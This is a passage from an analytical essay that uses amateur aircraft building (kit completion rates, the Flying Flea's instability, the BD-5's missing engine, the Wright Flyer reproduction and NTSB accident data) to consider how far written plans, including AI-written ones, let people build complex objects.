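A builder who gives up can sell the project, and the FAA lets the next amateur count the previous owner's work towards the major portion. The completion rate for kits is therefore higher than the rate for their first buyers. A kit that goes through three owners before it flies counts as one success in the forum calculation, although two of the owners failed to finish it.

One contributor to the 2020 discussion guessed that 90% of Van's kits will eventually fly but that only 30% of first buyers will finish. The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the RV-6 count, and the 30% figure rests mainly on advertisements for unfinished projects. In a 2007 thread, Captain Avgas counted 29 unfinished Van's projects for sale on the forum in 30 days. A similar count in 2012 came to 38, or about 460 a year, which might approach the number of new kits Van's sells. But some of the advertised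 projects may not have sold, and owners may have listed the same project more than once.

Builders give much more optimistic accounts of the people they know personally. One man with 20 years' experience of Van's aircraft had known about 40 people who committed to a project, and only five had given up. A group around Huntsville, Alabama, had started thirty-odd aircraft, and the original builders had finished most of them. These samples probably leave out people who bought a tail kit, stored it in the garage and never came to a meeting.

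Turner's figures may conflict with the Van's counts less than they seem to. Suppose that out of 100 tail kits, 45 have flown, 25 owners have given up and 30 projects are in progress or gathering dust. The abandonment rate is then 25%, as Turner says, and the completion rate is 45%. (A project that someone has not touched for eight years, but still means to finish, is hard to put in any column.)

### Why builders stop

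Turner gives five reasons why people quit. They want to fly more than they want to build, they refuse help, they don't plan, they have no time, or they lose the excitement. She mentions skill only in passing, when she recommends training. Her main example is a man called Tom, who had filled his garage and much of his house with aeroplane parts. He had the manuals in his kitchen but told her he didn't know what to do next. She helped him draw up a plan with time goals, and he flew the aircraft a few years later.

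Money problems tend to come late in a build. One RV-7 builder wrote in 2012 that the engine, propeller and electronics all have to be paid for about three years into the project, and that this is as big a hurdle as the building itself. Captain Avgas had noticed that many owners sold at about this stage. The expense may also explain a dip in apirkle's data, where only 28% of RV-10 kits numbered 500 to 599 had flown, against 44% of the previous hundred. Buyers got the later kits in about 2005, so they would have needed engines around the time of the financial crisis, although they had also had slightly less time to finish.

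Builders in the 2007 thread had married, divorced, had children, lost jobs or fallen ill. One had finished 95% of his aircraft and bought nearly everything he needed, but almost sold it because he had lost the will to continue. Another sold an RV-9A with most of the metalwork done and bought a flying RV-7 for less than it would have cost to finish the RV-9A. He counts as a failure in any completion rate, but he got an aeroplane and said he had learned a lot.

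Sometimes a kit supplier fails before a builder finishes. Godlewski (2026) reported in *Once-Shuttered Sonex Now Fully Operational* that Sonex shut down and was shipping kits and parts again three months later under a new owner. Customers who needed a part during those months could have been stuck, however skilled they were.

Poor workmanship does turn up in these discussions. One man was looking for second-hand elevators because his own "didn't turn out", and another project had reportedly passed through several hands after someone ground down its spar, the main beam of the wing. Builders may also under-report the problem, because it is easier to say they were busy than to admit they couldn't do the work. Blaming a lack of time can also be partly true, since someone who has to make the same part twice runs out of time sooner.

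The completion rate can't separate these causes. Let r be the share of builders whose money, time and motivation last, and s the share of those who have or can acquire the skill. Then

completion rate = r × s

If 40% of builders finish, perhaps all of them were able to do the work but only 40% kept going, or perhaps only 40% were able and all of those kept going. The completion rate therefore shows only that at least 40% could do the work with the help they had. Hobbyists are an imperfect guide to more dangerous builds because a person with funding, free time and a strong reason to finish would be much more likely to keep going than a hobbyist with a family, and so might succeed more often with no more skill.

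### How a kit carries skill

Marc Cook, an aviation journalist who has built two aircraft, recalled in FLYING Magazine's *Ultimate Issue* (2024) that designers once expected amateur builders to weld their own fuselage tubes, engine mounts and exhaust systems. The first comprehensive kits appeared in the 1970s. Over time, professionals took over making every flight-critical part, with better tools and usually to a higher standard than the customer could manage.

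Much of a metal aeroplane consists of thin sheets riveted to ribs and frames, and if the rivet holes are in the wrong places, the structure comes out crooked. With an early RV-6 kit, the builder had to position many of the parts and drill the holes in exactly the right spots. In later "matched-hole" kits, a computer-controlled machine has already punched corresponding holes in the parts to be joined, so the builder lines up the holes and the parts can fit together in only one way.

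Builders of the first matched-hole kits still had the tedious job of putting large sections together, drilling each hole to its final size, taking everything apart to remove the burrs (the rough edges left by drilling), and then reassembling and riveting it. The newest kits come with final-size holes, so builders can skip this drilling and dismantling.

Besides saving time, matched holes make mistakes obvious. If two holes don't line up, the builder knows immediately that something is wrong, and roughly where. Cook says the builder is either "way off or right on". The Glasgow physicists couldn't spot mistakes as easily because their sapphire readings were ambiguous.

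Van's said that computer-made parts cut the building time of the RV-8 by 40% compared with the older RV-4. It also sells "quick-build" versions of several kits, with large sections already assembled, and claims that these save another 35 to 40%. It is less clear whether quick-build kits also help more people finish. One experienced forum member said that he saw more quick-build kits than standard ones stalled in garages for years. That is only an impression, but owners of quick-build kits still have to find the time to finish them.

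When the FAA evaluated the kit for the RV-12, a small two-seater, its inspectors credited the manufacturer, Van's, with 37.6 of the 115 tasks listed in the *Amateur-Built Fabrication and Assembly Checklist (2009) (Fixed Wing)* (2010), or about 33%. Nearly all of that credit was for making parts. Van's got 0.8 of a point for making the wing ribs, for example, and nothing for fitting them. The builder still has to join the structure, run the fuel lines and cables, fit the canopy, and mount the engine and connect its controls.

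By that count, amateurs do two thirds of the work on one of the easiest aircraft to build. Fores wrote that teenagers in flying programmes had built dozens of RV-12s, and Leighton (2026), in *Students Build Van's RV-12iS Aircraft*, reported that school students in New Hampshire had built a recent version, which in October 2026 was still awaiting inspection and testing. But a friend of Fores who built an RV-3, a Van's design from the early 1970s, found that even with a kit it was very much a "scratch build". The FAA's percentage doesn't capture this difference because the FAA counts riveting as a task whether or not someone else has already worked out where the holes should go.

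The Van's figures don't clearly show that easier kits have a higher completion rate. The RV-6 and the much easier RV-12 are both at 41%, although the RV-12 reached that level while many of its kits were still fairly new. One possible reason is that easier kits attract less-skilled builders. Fores noticed this as Sonex kits became more complete, and noticed that these builders often hadn't understood what they were taking on. An easier kit can therefore lead to many more finished aircraft without raising the completion rate. The same could happen with AI-written plans if they persuade more people to try.

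### Receiving a text and receiving a part

A drawing gives the position of a hole as a number, and the builder has to measure it, mark it and drill it without letting the bit wander. A matched-hole kit comes with that work already done, so the customer doesn't need to learn to drill accurately. Collins pointed out that people can sometimes hand a bodily skill over to a machine, and the punch press that makes these holes is a good example.

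Written plans can't easily replace the press. Cook asked several kit companies what it would cost to start again if a tornado destroyed the factory but they kept their designs. Their estimates ranged from $5 million to $15 million. Even with all their documents and staff who knew how to use them, the companies would have needed millions of dollars' worth of buildings and tools before they could ship parts again.

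One advantage of drawings over kits is that they don't depend on a company staying in business. Builders have been making the Pietenpol Air Camper for almost a century. Plans clearly work for some people, since 578 of the finishers in the NTSB's data built from them. They succeeded by combining the drawings with skill they already had, learned on the job, or borrowed from friends.

An AI could explain a confusing drawing to a plans builder or improve a kit builder's manual, but it wouldn't supply the punched metal to either. Someone with only an AI-written plan is most like the plans builder, but all the completion rates calculated from actual counts are for kits. Turner's and MakerPlane's rough estimates include plans-built aircraft but don't separate them from the rest.

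## Aircraft plans and kits that failed in amateur hands

A builder can finish an aircraft exactly to the drawings and still fail because the drawings are wrong. If they put a wing in the wrong place, careful work will reproduce the error. It is easy to confuse a faulty plan with a builder's departure from a sound one, because people who hear that a home-made aeroplane has crashed tend to blame whoever made it.

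Some projects failed for reasons other than bad plans or poor workmanship. Customers who bought the BD-5 kit in the 1970s received airframe parts but no engine. The team that copied the Wright brothers' first aeroplane for its centenary in 2003 built it accurately but couldn't get it to fly on the day.

### The Flying Flea

Henri Mignet, a French radio engineer, was by his own account a poor pilot. He had trouble coordinating turns and avoiding stalls, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. He set out to design an aeroplane that an amateur could build easily and fly safely without much skill. His HM.14, or "Flying Flea", had one wing above the pilot and a second close behind it. The pilot raised or lowered the nose by tilting the whole front wing. The Flea first flew in 1933, and the next year Mignet published a book with plans and instructions. An English edition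 soon followed.

Amateurs could follow the book. Edgar Davis built a Flea in a garage in Bath in about a year, with his fiancée helping on the fabric. The RAF Museum, which displays his aircraft, cites an estimate of 500 under construction in Britain in 1936. *Flying Flea Tests*, a newspaper report from that October in Papers Past, put the number of British builders the previous winter at nearly 1,000. Only 76 British-registered Fleas received authorisation to fly between July 1935 and May 1939, according to the museum's history of Davis's aircraft, *HM.14 'Flying Flea' G-AEEH*. That is 8 to 15% of the estimated projects, but it is a poor measure of the builders' skill because many of them must have stopped when they heard about the accidents.

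Barnaby Wainfan, an aerodynamics engineer, describes these accidents in *Wind Tunnel*, his Kitplanes column. When pilots lowered the nose to land, the Flea dived more and more steeply until it hit the ground, instead of settling into a steady glide. In a second column, he counts at least seven such accidents, while one report from the time put the number at 11. He notes that a few ordinary mishaps or cases of poor workmanship would not have caused much alarm in an amateur-built aircraft, but people became suspicious of the design because the Fleas were crashing in the same strange way.

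Lack of flying skill couldn't explain all the deaths in Flying Fleas. The test pilot of the Air League, a British organisation that promoted flying, died in a Flea at Penshurst, and a chief flying instructor in the Royal Air Force died in another, according to *The "Flying Flea"*, a June 1936 article on Papers Past.

The Air League wanted the government to test a Flea in the large wind tunnel at Farnborough. Sir Philip Sassoon, a junior air minister, told Parliament in May 1936 that the tunnel was busy with more urgent work. He added that Fleas were not all identical, so testing one would not settle the question for the rest (Hansard, 1936). This was a reasonable worry, since people had built them in their garages. Even so, he agreed in June to have one tested if somebody sent it in.

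The testers at Farnborough measured their Flea and found that both wings were twisted, with tip angles that differed by up to 1.5 degrees. French engineers tested a different home-built Flea in the full-size wind tunnel at Chalais-Meudon. The two sets of results differed in detail, but both aircraft had the same dangerous instability, which is good evidence that the fault lay in the plan.

When a gust pushes down the nose of a stable aircraft, the airflow tends to push it back up. For this to happen, the centre of gravity has to be ahead of a balance point called the neutral point. Engineers express the distance between the two as the static margin:

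static margin = (xₙ − x_g) / c

Here xₙ and x_g are the distances of the neutral point and the centre of gravity behind the front edge of the wing, and c is the wing's width from front to back. A negative margin means a small disturbance tends to grow. The British testers found the Flea unstable in normal flight if its centre of gravity was more than 40% of the way back along the front wing, and many Fleas flew with it as far back as 50%. Treating 40% as the neutral point gives a Flea at 50% a static margin of 0.40 − 0.50, or −10%.

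The instability got worse as the wings met the air at a lower angle, as happens when a pilot flies faster or starts a dive. To begin a descent, the pilot had to push the stick forward and then immediately pull it back past where it had started. If the pilot had held it forward, the nose would have dropped faster and faster. If the aircraft pitched far enough nose-down relative to the airflow (9 degrees in the French test, 15 in the British), even pulling the stick all the way back could not bring the nose up.

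Mignet had probably never seen any of this. His prototype had only 17 horsepower, so it flew at the low speeds where the Flea handled well, and he was too timid a pilot to dive it on purpose. Later builders fitted stronger engines and flew faster. The pilot also sat behind the centre of gravity, so a heavier pilot moved the centre of gravity further back. Wainfan suspects that the heavier pilots also chose bigger engines.

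Builders who changed the engine had no way of knowing that this was dangerous, and even an exact copy of the design was unsafe. *Flying Flea Tests* summarises a technical report that called a "100 per cent" Mignet machine dangerous because its pilot could not right it once it dived.

According to Mignet, the prototype had flown for eight hours when he published the book. Wainfan notes that current US rules require 25 or 40 hours of testing for a newly finished homebuilt, depending on its engine and propeller, even when the design is well proven. More hours would probably have helped Mignet only if he had flown faster, dived more steeply or let heavier people fly the prototype.

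A correct limit on the centre of gravity would have fitted in one sentence of the book and might have prevented many of the crashes. But Mignet did not know it was needed, so explaining himself more clearly would not have fixed the book. An experienced designer might have spotted part of the problem on paper, since a centre of gravity too far back is dangerous in any aeroplane. E. L. Baynes, who designed a modified Flea with no tendency to dive, publicly blamed this for the French accidents in October 1936. How far the centre of gravity sat below the front wing also mattered, but this was harder to foresee because the effect is small enough to ignore in most aircraft.

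Other experts' explanations could have misled builders. Mignet had claimed that air rushing through the gap between the wings protected the Flea from stalling. After the crashes, one writer argued that this "slot effect" became too strong and forced the nose down, while another argued that it disappeared and left the front wing useless. The tunnel measurements contradicted both theories, so a builder who revised the plans to suit either one would not have fixed the problem.

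The first news of the tests was misleading. In September 1936, the Evening Post's *Britain's Flying Fleas* reported that the Flea under test would not enter the fatal dive, and predicted that more Fleas would soon be in the air. The full British report came out in November, and the Air League sent an account of the tests to every owner it knew of, according to Papers Past's *The "Flying Flea."* France banned the Flea in 1936, and the RAF Museum dates the British ban to the summer of 1937. Britain issued authorisations until 1939, so the ban may have allowed modified versions. Mignet and others eventually corrected the design, and many later aircraft of the same type have flown safely.

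### The BD-5 and its missing engine

The BD-5 was a tiny single-seater with its propeller at the back, designed by the American Jim Bede. In *Bede Fever* (1973), Olcott wrote that it attracted people because they could build it themselves for about $3,000 and it would fly at nearly 200 mph on 40 horsepower. Thousands paid $5 for an information pack, and many also put down a $200 deposit.

Bede had about 4,000 orders for the BD-5 kit before the aircraft had climbed more than a few feet, if both of the following accounts are right. According to the hobby site Pilotfriend, Bede accepted the first deposit in February 1971, first flew the prototype in September and had 4,000 kit orders by December. The Autopian's *The Tiny Bede BD-5 Was a Homebuilt Plane With Remarkable Abilities* dates the first flight above a few feet to May 1972. On that flight the engine overheated and filled the cockpit with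 smoke.

The design needed an engine that was small, light, powerful and reliable. Bede tried one snowmobile engine, failed to get a supply deal, and switched to another made by the German company Hirth. According to *BD5 engines*, an enthusiast's history on Rob de Bie's website, a prototype came down on a country road on its 33rd flight, in October 1972, after a broken control cable stopped the engine. Bede was nevertheless soon shipping airframe parts and telling customers that the engine would follow. A writer for Air Facts, an aviation journal, recalled that the company let visitors fly the jet version but not the propeller one, and thought the reason was easy to guess.

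Hirth went bankrupt in 1975 with 3,000 engines on the production line still lacking pistons, according to AOPA, the US pilots' association. Bede mortgaged his family home to save the programme, but he lost the home and his company went bankrupt too. Customers had to finish their aircraft on their own from kits that had arrived piecemeal. Bede later said it hurt him most that so many of them couldn't finish.

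Plane & Pilot's *Bede BD-5B* reports about 12,000 deposits for a planned factory-built version and more than 5,000 kits delivered, compared with 3,000 kits in the count that found fewer than 150 ever flew. AOPA found 328 BD-5s of all types on the US register, though registration doesn't prove that an aircraft has flown. The completion rate is about 3% on the most pessimistic figures (150 of 5,000) and 11% on the most optimistic (328 of 3,000). Both are far below the roughly 40 to 55% for Van's tail kits. About 30 BD-5s are still flying, according to Plane & Pilot.

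A better building manual could not have solved the BD-5's lack of a suitable engine. At most, Bede could have told customers plainly that none was in production, and many of them would then have kept their money. Customers could also have found this out simply by asking whether anyone had flown a BD-5 for long with the promised engine. They did not need to know aerodynamics to ask, but the people best able to answer worked for Bede.

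The missing engine also left builders with design work that went beyond following a plan. Anyone who chose a different engine had to work out how to mount it, cool it and balance its weight. Some owners managed this. In *BD-5 Micro*, Tinbuzzard described buying an untouched partial kit, already third-hand, for $500. He flew it in 1997 after four and a half years of work, with an Austrian Rotax engine, longer wings and a reshaped rear fuselage. By then, other companies were selling BD-5 parts and he could learn from two decades of other people's attempts.

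Other builders installed engines that nobody had tested in the aircraft, sometimes with what AOPA calls "tragic results". AOPA counts 54 accidents in the federal database, or about one for every six BD-5s on the register. That total covers every model and several decades, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the early flights were or how many of the accidents began with the engine. Some builders who solved the engine problem on their own still had an aircraft that was hard to fly because of the first version's small wing, which Bede later enlarged.

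### Rebuilding the Wright Flyer

By contrast, the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer had worked, but the brothers left no plans. They kept much of the detail in their heads, partly from fear that competitors would steal it. Ken Hyde is a retired airline pilot whose group, the Wright Experience, builds exact copies of their aircraft. He first ran into the lack of plans in 1992, when a US Army museum ordered a later Wright model. He expected to get drawings from another museum, but there were none, and six months passed before his team cut any wood, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Airplanes Seeking Good Home*.

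In 2000, the EAA hired Hyde's group to build a 1903 Flyer and fly it at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, exactly a century after the original flight. Ford paid for the reproduction, which Flying's *Remembering the Centennial of Flight* puts at $1.2 million. The original had cost the Wrights about $1,000. The surviving original was not a safe template because it had been damaged and rebuilt several times.

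Hyde's team collected 33 feet of documents and still found gaps. Refermat's *A Trip Back in Time* describes how they filled some. Nobody still made the muslin that covered the wings, but a great-grandniece of the Wrights lent a piece of the original. It showed how tight the weave had to be, and marks left by the ribs showed their width. An expert woodcarver studied the original propellers to work out which hand tools the brothers had used, then carved copies. Each produced 64.2 pounds of thrust at the test speed, compared with the 67.1 pounds the Wrights had recorded. The engine records gave 4 inches as the diameter of both the piston and, apparently, the hole it had to slide in. The piston could not have slid in a hole of the same diameter, so the builders made it three thousandths of an inch smaller.

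The Wrights also lengthened the handle that controlled the Flyer's pitch but never recorded the change, so someone working only from their notes would have built the version that crashed. On 14 December 1903, that version left the ground but pitched badly and broke a skid on landing. Three days later, with the longer handle, the Flyer flew. AVweb's *The Wright Experience* explains that Hyde's team discovered the change by comparing enhanced photographs from the two dates.

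The Wrights could have filled most of these gaps by writing more, but that would not have removed the difficulty of flying the aircraft. In *Reflections on the Wright Experience…*, Kochersberger, an engineering professor and one of the reproduction's pilots, gives its static margin in level flight as −17%. The figure isn't strictly comparable with the Flea's −10%, because the wings differ and the Flea became less stable in a dive, but the Flyer was clearly very unstable. A major difference from the Flea is that the Flyer's pilots knew this in advance, trained for it, and flew only a few feet above sand.

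Experienced pilots had to unlearn habits from stable aircraft. The four pilots on Hyde's team practised on a simulator and made more than 140 short flights in a copy of the Wrights' 1902 glider, towed behind a truck. Scott Crossfield, the first pilot to fly at twice the speed of sound, supervised. Even so, Hyde told AVweb in *Learning To Fly Again For The First Time* that he wished for "two-and-a-half or three hours of dual [instruction] with Wilbur Wright".

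According to EAA's *Pilot's Success Prepares Crew for First Flight Re-enactment 100 Years Later* (2003), the reproduction flew more than 100 feet on its first attempt, on 20 November 2003, into a wind of 15 to 18 mph. Five days later it pitched over just after lift-off with another pilot at the controls. She was unhurt, and the team repaired the aircraft and flew it again on 3 December.

It rained all morning on 17 December. At about 12:35, in front of about 35,000 people, Kochersberger started down the launch rail. The Flyer rose perhaps six inches and came down in the mud. AVweb's *One Magnificent Belly Flop…* reports that the wind had dropped below the 10 knots (11.5 mph) the Flyer needed to lift off from that length of rail, and that the damp had reduced the engine's output by several horsepower. Hyde also blamed the rail. The team had waxed its top instead of painting it, so water collected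 in beads, and the front roller pushed the water forward until it blew back and stopped one of the four cylinders. The team tried again later that afternoon, but the wind died and Kochersberger shut off the engine.

The wind mattered so much because a headwind gives the wings part of their speed for free. If the aircraft needs an airspeed V to lift off and the headwind is w, it has to reach a ground speed of V − w on the rail. At constant acceleration, the distance it needs is then

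d ∝ (V − w)²

Hyde had said beforehand that the Flyer needed an airspeed of about 27 mph. If the headwind drops from 17 to 7 mph, the speed it must gain on the rail doubles from 10 to 20 mph, which takes four times the distance. A stronger wind would not fully solve the problem, because Hyde estimated after the test flights that the pilot could control the aircraft only between about 22 and 30 mph, and a sudden gust could push it out of that range.

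The team knew most of this and had written it down. Before each flight, Kochersberger's group plotted the take-off distance for different winds and engine speeds. HeraldNet's *Wright brothers replica planes just won't fly* reported before the event that a group of retired aerospace engineers in California had done their own wind-tunnel tests and warned publicly that an exact copy would fly only in near-perfect conditions. Hyde had told AVweb, "We're still not sure we can do it." Conditions had been excellent on 16 December, but the team didn't dare fly the day before the ceremony.

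After he got home, Hyde found notes by Wilbur Wright about a demonstration for reporters in May 1904. It took place in light rain and too little wind, with one cylinder misfiring, and ended in "a run down the track and a flop onto the ground". If the team had read the notes earlier, they would have had one more warning, but still a crowd, a television audience and a fixed date. A note about wax on the rail would have been more useful, but the Wrights may never have had reason to write one.

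The reproduction is therefore only a partial failure. It flew at least twice, so the builders had recovered enough of the design and the flying skill to fly it, but they couldn't do so on demand.

### Plans that nobody has tested

Mignet's book was clear and complete enough for hundreds of amateurs to start building from it, but the aircraft it described was dangerous. A plan's clarity and completeness are not evidence that it is correct. An expert reader can find mistakes that break a known rule, such as a centre of gravity too far back, but mistakes that depend on something nobody yet understands will probably go unnoticed until someone builds the design and tries it in the conditions where it fails.

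The same applies to a plan written by an AI. An AI could probably find the Flea's flaw today, because the calculation is now routine and engineers have explained the accidents in print. It might also find new flaws by calculation or simulation, depending on how good the model of the object is. The simulator for the 1903 Flyer matched the real flights well. But Hyde's data predicted that his copy of a later Wright aircraft would need more than 200 feet to leave the ground. When he taxied it, it took off after about 125 feet, and he flew it for ten minutes before hitting a tree and breaking his wrist.

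Faults could also be harder to recognise in AI-written plans. Hundreds of people built the Flea from one book, so a few identical crashes pointed to the design, and the Air League could write to the owners. If a chatbot writes a slightly different plan for each user, the failures may have little in common, each builder may conclude that he made a mistake, and nobody would have a list of owners to warn.

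Untested plans may contain hidden mistakes, but this only partly reduces the risk of deliberate harm. A mistake may stop a builder who has no way to test, or who can't tell a bad plan from his own bad work. But many Fleas flew well before the dive that killed their pilots, and someone who needed only one successful flight might never have discovered the flaw.

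## Accidents in finished amateur-built aircraft

The Flying Flea was dangerous because its plans were wrong. Most builders today start from kits or plans that other people have already built and flown aircraft from, so their accidents show what can still go wrong in a finished aircraft with a sound design. The NTSB's 2012 study is still the fullest account of these accidents.

Investigators compared accident records from 2001 to 2010 for amateur-built aircraft and similar factory-built ones. They also looked closely at all 224 amateur-built accidents of 2011, which involved 227 aircraft and 300 people. Fifty-four of these accidents were fatal, and 67 people died. The investigators used the EAA's survey, which had 4,923 usable responses, for information about builders and owners in general.

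### How much more often they crash

Amateur-built aircraft had 21.17 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2010, compared with 9.49 for the factory-built group. For fatal accidents, the rates were 5.27 and 1.56. The amateur-built rate was therefore 2.2 times as high for all accidents and 3.4 times as high for fatal ones. The gap was wider over the whole decade, for which the NTSB put the amateur-built rate at 2.5 to 3 times the factory-built rate for all accidents and about 4 times for fatal ones.

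The factory-built group consisted of single-engine piston aeroplanes, piston helicopters, balloons and gliders on personal and business flights. The NTSB thinks its method probably missed some of this group's flying, which would make factory-built aircraft look more dangerous than they were and understate the gap between them and amateur-built aircraft.

The gap is narrower per aircraft than per flight hour, because amateur-built aircraft fly less. In 2010 they flew about 42 hours each on average, against 58 for the factory-built group, and about one in 440 had a fatal accident. They are much more dangerous than factory-built aircraft, but nearly all of them go through any given year without a fatal accident.

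The figures for fatal accidents are more reliable than those for minor ones, which owners sometimes hide. A columnist for AVweb knew of at least two cases in which the owner and his friends rushed the wreckage into a hangar and shut the door. One man, with his arm in a sling and a crumpled rudder in his hand, told a news crew that he knew nothing about a plane crash.

### The first few hours

The NTSB knew the flight hours of 1,622 amateur-built aircraft that had accidents from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 152 (9%) had flown fewer than 10 hours, compared with only 18 of 6,450 factory-built aircraft (0.3%). This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most factory-built aircraft in service are old, and manufacturers test new ones before customers fly them.

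Comparing amateur-built aircraft at different ages is more useful. The table below shows the number of accidents at each stage of an aircraft's life, divided by the length of that stage.

| Hours flown since new | Accidents | Accidents per hour of that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 102 | 20 |
| 5–10 | 50 | 10 |
| 10–40 | 136 | 4.5 |
| 40–100 | 263 | 4.4 |
| 100–500 | 714 | 1.8 |
| 500–1,000 | 258 | 0.5 |

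The last rows are low partly because many aircraft had not yet flown that much. But nearly every finished aircraft eventually reaches 40 hours, so the drop over the first three rows is probably real. Each of the first five hours was about four and a half times as dangerous as an hour between the 10th and the 40th.

The 2011 accidents followed a similar pattern. Among the aircraft with known hours, nearly half of those that still belonged to their builders had flown less than 50 hours, against about 10% of those that their owners had bought used. (The hours were unknown for about a third of each group.)

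Ten of the 2011 accidents happened on the first flight of a newly built aircraft, and the builder was flying in nine of them. The NTSB doesn't say how many first flights there were that year, but the active amateur-built fleet grew by about 4,600 between 2001 and 2010, so builders were probably finishing at least 500 aircraft a year. On that basis, no more than about 2% of first flights ended in an accident.

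A 2% chance of an accident is very high for a single flight. At the average rate for amateur-built aircraft, the chance of an accident in an hour of flying is about 0.02%. Still, about 98% or more of the builders who reached a first flight completed it without an accident. They usually had a proven design and years of flying experience, and they had spent years on the build. Builders like these who finish an aircraft usually end up with one that works at least once.

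The FAA tries to limit the early danger by keeping pilots away from populated areas and banning passengers during the flight-test period. The NTSB counts 32 accidents in this period in its summary of the 2011 cases but 34 in the body of the study, and doesn't explain the difference. Either number is about 15% of the year's accidents. Eight of the 34 were fatal. Eleven began with engine failure and ten with loss of control in flight, including four of the fatal ones.

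The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2012), a letter to the FAA, reports that the pilots in these accidents had a median of 1,000 hours of flying experience but only 4 hours in the type of aircraft they were testing. They could have practised in somebody else's finished aircraft of the same type, but the 4-hour median suggests that most had done little of this.

Testing is also largely unsupervised. At the end of the test period, the builder certifies in the logbook that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics, and nobody has to check the test plan or the results. In the EAA survey, 37% of builders described their test plan as very detailed, 47% as somewhat detailed and 16% as somewhat informal. The NTSB wanted the FAA to review both the plan and the results, but it couldn't show that poor plans had caused accidents because the accident files contained no consistent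 evidence about test plans.

### Engines, control and structure

The NTSB assigns each accident one "defining event". The table gives the main ones for 2001 to 2010 as shares of each group's accidents.

| Defining event | Amateur-built, all | Factory-built, all | Amateur-built, fatal | Factory-built, fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 23.2% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.5% |
| Loss of control in flight | 23.1% | 13.7% | 43.9% | 29.7% |
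| Failure of another system or part | 9.4% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 3.6% |
| Collision with objects or terrain | 11.7% | 18.1% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Weather | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 16.0% |

Combining these shares with the accident rates gives an estimate of where the extra fatal accidents come from. For every 100 fatal accidents in the factory-built group, amateur-built aircraft would have about 400 in the same number of flight hours. Loss of control in flight would account for about 30 of the 100 and 176 of the 400, or nearly half of the 300 extra accidents. Failures of the engine or another part would account for about 12 and 96, or a little over a quarter of the extra accidents. Loss of control therefore explains more of the gap than mechanical failure, although mechanical failure shows the largest proportional increase.

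Half of the loss-of-control accidents in 2011 happened on take-off or in the initial climb. Some pilots lifted off at too low a speed or climbed too steeply and stalled. One of the accidents involved a 64-year-old student pilot on the first flight of an aeroplane he had built. It had its third wheel under the tail, a layout that pilots need specific training to fly, and he had never flown one like it. The tail came up faster than he expected, and he lost control.

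Factory-built aircraft have the same problem. Walsh (2026) reports in *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows* that loss of control in flight accounted for 44% of fixed-wing deaths in US general aviation (roughly, civil flying other than the airlines) from 2016 to 2025.

The study's count of engine failures is less certain. Ron Wanttaja, who keeps his own database of homebuilt accidents, reviewed the study in Kitplanes' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety Study*. He praised its methods but objected that it counted unexplained losses of power as engine failures. More than 10% of homebuilt accidents start with a loss of power that investigators can't explain, and in some cases they have restarted the engine afterwards. Wanttaja suspects that many of these losses were caused by carburettor ice or vapour in the fuel line, which can disappear before anyone looks. Without the unexplained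 cases, the share of accidents attributed to engine failure would fall from 23% to about 13% or less.

Investigations sometimes find little about what caused an accident. In one 2011 case, a flight instructor agreed to test a small wooden aeroplane that someone else had built. He inspected it, read the paperwork and thought it was fit to fly. The engine slowly lost power after take-off, and he hit a barn while trying to get back. The owner took the engine apart and found nothing wrong.

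When investigators found a cause, it was often a small mistake. A badly installed coolant hose came off one engine, and a misplaced hose clamp wore through an oil line on another. Loose or cross-threaded spark plugs led to two more accidents, but a certified mechanic had overhauled one of those engines and a factory had reconditioned the other, so amateurs weren't the only ones making such mistakes. Converted car engines may be riskier than aircraft engines, since they powered 15% of the accident aircraft in 2011 but accounted for 23% of the engine failures.

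Structural failure was surprisingly uncommon in the NTSB study, given how much of the structure amateurs put together. Structural work may be what plans and kits handle best, because the designer has worked out the strength of each part in advance. Errors such as a missing rivet or a misplaced hole are also visible, whereas a hose that will work loose after four hours looks much like one that won't.

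A later study, *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025), found more structural trouble in fatal accidents from 1989 to 2023. Equipment failure caused twice as large a share of the accidents in amateur-built aircraft as in factory-built aircraft. The airframe was the largest category of these failures in amateur-built aircraft, at 36%, and builder or manufacturer error caused 55% of the airframe failures.

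The two findings are compatible, because the later study measures shares of a small group, fatal accidents started by equipment failure. Equipment failure starts about 8% of general aviation accidents. If it starts about 16% of fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft, then airframe failure starts about 6% of them. The method may also favour structural cases, because the researchers searched accident reports for words such as "fatigue", "corrosion" and "separated", which would find a wing that came off more easily than an engine that stopped for no known reason. They also left out non-fatal accidents, and only 8 of the 57 engine failures in 2011 were fatal. Even so, 6% of fatal accidents is enough to show that some amateurs make dangerous structural mistakes.

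### The fuel-system test

In April 2011, the pilot of a newly built four-seat Van's RV-10 with about four hours of flight time noticed low fuel pressure. A little later he smelled smoke and saw a fire in front of his right foot. He put the fire out and landed in a pasture. Investigators found a loose fuel-line fitting at the engine's fuel pump.

The NTSB found similar problems in older records, including wrongly installed fuel lines, crimped vents, leaks and a system that couldn't supply enough pressure. It proposed requiring builders to test the fuel system and submit the results before the FAA would let them fly. The FAA already recommends a test to check whether the system can deliver at least one and a half times the fuel the engine uses at full throttle, with the aircraft tilted as if climbing.

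A builder can use the test to find out whether the fuel system works, even if he has no idea what might be wrong with it. A better manual could not do this, because someone who has crimped a vent without noticing will think he followed the instructions.

Wanttaja agreed that everyone should do the test but doubted that making people report it would help much. His database has 94 accidents involving fuel-system problems between 2001 and 2010. Eleven happened on the first flight, one of them fatal. Blocked or leaking fuel systems caused more accidents in the first hour than in the other 39 hours of a typical flight-test period. These figures support testing on the ground, but they also suggest that the rule would prevent at most about one first-flight accident a year, or fewer if some of those builders had already done the test. The rule would have more effect on the NTSB's figures if undetected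 fuel problems also caused some of the unexplained losses of power, but nobody knows how many.

### Building an aircraft and learning to fly it

A new aircraft is risky because the builder may have made mistakes and because the pilot has never flown it. Accidents in used aircraft help separate these causes, since someone else has already flown those aircraft.

Fourteen of the 2011 accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a used amateur-built aircraft, and ten happened on the first flight of a newly built one. The new owner was not always at the controls, as some had asked a friend, an instructor or a professional to fly. Five of the 14 accidents were fatal. Five of the 14 began with loss of control in the air, two with loss of control on the ground, and three with a mechanical failure. Unfamiliarity with an aircraft can therefore be dangerous even for a pilot who did not build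 it.

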